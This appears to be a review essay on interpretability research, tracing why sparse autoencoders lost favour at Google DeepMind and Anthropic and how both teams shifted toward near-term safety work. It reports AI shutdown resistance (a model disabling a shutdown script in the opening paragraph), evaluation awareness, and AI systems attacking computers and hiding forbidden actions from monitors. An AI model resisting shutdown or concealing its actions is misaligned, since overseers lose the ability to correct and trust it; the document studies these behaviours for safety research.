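The team's main example is a study of why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown. The model was solving a series of mathematics problems and learned that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown before it had finished. It sometimes disabled a script to prevent this. The researchers read its reasoning and found confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied. They needed no access to its activations.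 Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 strengthened the Google DeepMind team's view. Steering the model with a direction derived from a single pair of prompts had raised the measured rate of misalignment from zero to about 8%. Google DeepMind wrote that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier, but SAEs did not beat the simple direction.

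The team also recommends a time limit for open-ended exploration, and aims for two weeks in its own work. The sprint on SAE probes shows a danger in this advice, because two weeks were enough to find a promising result but not to build the baseline that made the result disappear. The team does insist on baselines for anyone proposing a method, and it allows extensions when there are signs of progress.

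Some of the team's reasons for changing course had little to do with SAEs. Recent models show behaviour that earlier ones did not, such as deception and evaluation awareness, so researchers can study these problems directly. The team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives special weight to the chance that artificial general intelligence will arrive in two to five years. It answered "Maybe?" to the question of whether it was giving up, because it had abandoned the goal of reverse-engineering models completely but thought its new approach would do more for safety.

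### The case for ambitious work

A critic in the discussion of Google DeepMind's post argued that this kind of planning could steer people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had formed them. Another participant replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Famous breakthroughs are also a biased sample, because few people remember open-ended projects that led nowhere.

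A Google DeepMind team accepted that undirected research might produce the most important insights, though its members disagreed about how much of it there should be. The team wanted some researchers to continue such research, but suspected that the field already had too much curiosity-driven work because researchers enjoy it.

The post gives a good example of such work from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. The team started with a vague question, "What is the Assistant?" (the character a chatbot plays), and explored for a month or two without a clear goal. They found that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to represent this character. They could then ask measurable questions, such as whether holding the model at a high value along that direction made it harder to manipulate. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result, but not very helpful during the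 research. Google DeepMind attributed the team's success partly to good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers do not have.

Potts doubts the field has given full reverse-engineering enough time. The DeepMind researchers spent about four years on a goal that might take 40 or even 400. But a team that expects to need results within a decade can accept this estimate and still choose other work.

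Cammarata offers another explanation for the popularity of SAEs. The field began by studying neurons and circuits directly. In Cammarata's view, it turned to methods such as SAEs because misread examples had convinced researchers that networks were hopelessly tangled. If so, researchers chose SAEs because of a mistaken scientific belief, not just because SAEs were easy to use or show off. That would also give a different reason for optimism, because researchers could continue the ambitious project by studying the network's own neurons instead. Cammarata's evidence is still contested, particularly for language models.

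### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had substantially changed its priorities over the past year. The team had mainly tried to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how the components work together. It now gives more attention to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing basic research, including research on ways to describe a model's thinking at other levels of abstraction.

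Lindsey connects the change to new safety needs. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only its text may miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Researchers investigating such incidents often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

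These needs would have arisen even if SAEs had passed every test, so they are not evidence that decomposition failed. Still, a decomposition that explained models well would have been an obvious tool for the new work.

Anthropic's apparent move away from SAEs was also only partial. Potts dates it to March 2025, when Anthropic seemed to favour transcoders and crosscoders. These methods are closely related to SAEs and share the aim of decomposing a model. An SAE rebuilds an activation from sparse latents, while a transcoder uses sparse latents to predict a component's output from its input. In June 2026 Anthropic published a project from its fellows programme on a new kind of SAE, in which the researchers called SAEs "a valuable tool".

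### Habits, technical faults and new priorities

Convenient experiments better explain why researchers were slow to recognise the problems with SAEs than why the problems existed. Stronger baselines in 2023 would probably have shown sooner that SAEs did poorly on many tasks, but would not have improved SAEs' performance. The training objective would still have encouraged absorption, and reconstructions would still have lost information.

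However, the technical faults do not explain when researchers lost confidence. In July 2024, Bushnaq described how much SAEs degraded a model's predictions, well before the end of the period when Potts thinks the field was committed to them. Researchers could reasonably have kept going in the hope of fixing such faults, but without comparisons on useful tasks, they had little basis for judging whether they were making progress.

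New priorities had different effects at the two companies. The DeepMind researchers justified their decision in March 2025 mainly with test results. In December, they added their broader argument about newer models and urgent safety work. At Anthropic, Lindsey put the needs of safety work first.

The best testimony that habits mattered comes from Google DeepMind researchers, because they were criticising their own work. They had designed SAEs that scored better on the standard measures, and later concluded that they could not tell what those improvements meant. This is strong evidence about one influential team. Free tools, training costs and publicity plausibly influenced the field as a whole, but that influence has not been measured.
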